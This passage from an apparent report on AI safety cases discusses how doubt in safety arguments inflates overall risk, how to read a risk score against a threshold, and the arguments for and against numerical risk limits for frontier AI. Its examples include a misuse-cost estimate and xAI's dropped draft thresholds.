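A developer can make a strong claim, such as "the model poses no cyber risk", or a weaker numerical claim that deserves more confidence. When the claimed risk is very small, doubt about the argument can add more to the overall risk than the claimed risk does. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that the yearly chance of a disaster is one in a million, but thinks it would be one in 1,000 if the argument is wrong. The overall chance is about one in 20,000, or 50 times the claimed figure. Halving the doubt would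 almost halve the overall chance, while reducing the claimed risk to one in a billion would hardly change it.

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence for part of a safety case about cyber misuse. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold, so 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each component. The misuse example by Clymer and colleagues has about ten basic claims that need evidence. If these were independent and a reviewer were 95% sure of each, the reviewer would be only 60% sure that all ten were true.

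Barrett and colleagues point out that the result depends on how the argument is structured. Confidence would be higher if several different arguments supported the same claim. To estimate the inputs more repeatably, they had language models act as an expert panel. Repeatability helps a reviewer check the procedure, but a panel can give the same wrong answer every time. They found the estimation process useful for improving a safety case, but left open whether anyone can achieve the very high confidence that the most serious harms would require.

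### What a risk score of 0.18 would mean

Lee and colleagues' reusable patterns for AI safety cases include accepting a model if it meets a threshold. They mention risk scores as one substitute when evaluators have no correct answers to compare a model's outputs with. If a developer reports a risk score of 0.18 against a limit of 0.25, the model passes, but it is unclear what this shows about its safety.

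If 0.18 is the yearly probability of a serious accident, the limit is alarmingly high. If it is the share of test requests that produced a harmful answer, the result depends on how difficult the requests were. It could also be a likelihood rating multiplied by a severity rating, in which case 0.18 might describe an unlikely catastrophe (0.2 × 0.9) or a common nuisance (0.9 × 0.2).

Ratings also don't behave like measured quantities. An expert who rates a likelihood at 0.2 may mean "unlikely", which could stand for one in ten or one in 10,000. The score is 28% below the limit, but that doesn't make the model 28% safer than required. If two teams reasonably score the same model 0.18 and 0.28, it passes with one and fails with the other.

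Such a score can still help a developer compare two versions of a model, as long as the same people score both in the same way. To turn the score into a statistical target, the developer would have to supply the missing parts of a complete claim and justify the limit of 0.25.

### The dispute over numbers

A company that releases a model accepts some level of risk, whether or not it states one. Koessler and colleagues argue that stating that level beforehand makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. A limit on deaths or damage also applies to the harm itself, so a company can treat hacking and biological weapons consistently, and engineers can choose better safeguards as the technology changes.

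Numbers also make it easier to notice when a company weakens its standards. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which were missing from the final version of August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability. Outsiders could not have seen this conflict if the draft had only promised to avoid "unacceptable cyber risk", because they would have had nothing to compare with the test results.

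Numbers can also help people find what they disagree about. In the misuse example, two experts who gave different verdicts on the assistant might find that they agree about the safeguards and disagree only about whether 100 or 200 people a year would attempt an attack.

The main objection is that the estimates aren't good enough. Koessler and colleagues themselves call risk estimates for frontier AI "highly unreliable". Ziosi and colleagues warn that a numerical score can give a false sense of precision, and that some harms, such as violations of human rights, are hard to quantify. A company that sets limits only on the harms it can quantify may neglect the others.

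A numerical limit also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. The developer whose assistant adds $15 million of harm could meet the $10 million limit by assuming that only 100 people would attempt an attack, and no outsider could prove otherwise. People who agree on every estimate may still disagree about how much risk to accept in exchange for better medicines or cheaper software. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to settle that question.

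Calling a risk "low" is also an estimate, with these same problems, and is harder to criticise than a number. But an unreliable number can do more harm than a vague word if people treat it as a measurement. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, and to carry more weight if estimates improve.

Developers could already set firm limits on some quantities they measure, such as the hours a red team needs to defeat the safeguards, the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that gets through, or the time it takes to block a new jailbreak. They could also publish estimates of yearly harm as ranges, with every input listed. In the misuse example, the developer would have good grounds to claim that the safeguards add a day of work per request, but weaker grounds to claim that they remove 90% of the added risk. The estimate of $7.5 million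 a year would still depend on a guess about how many people would attempt an attack.
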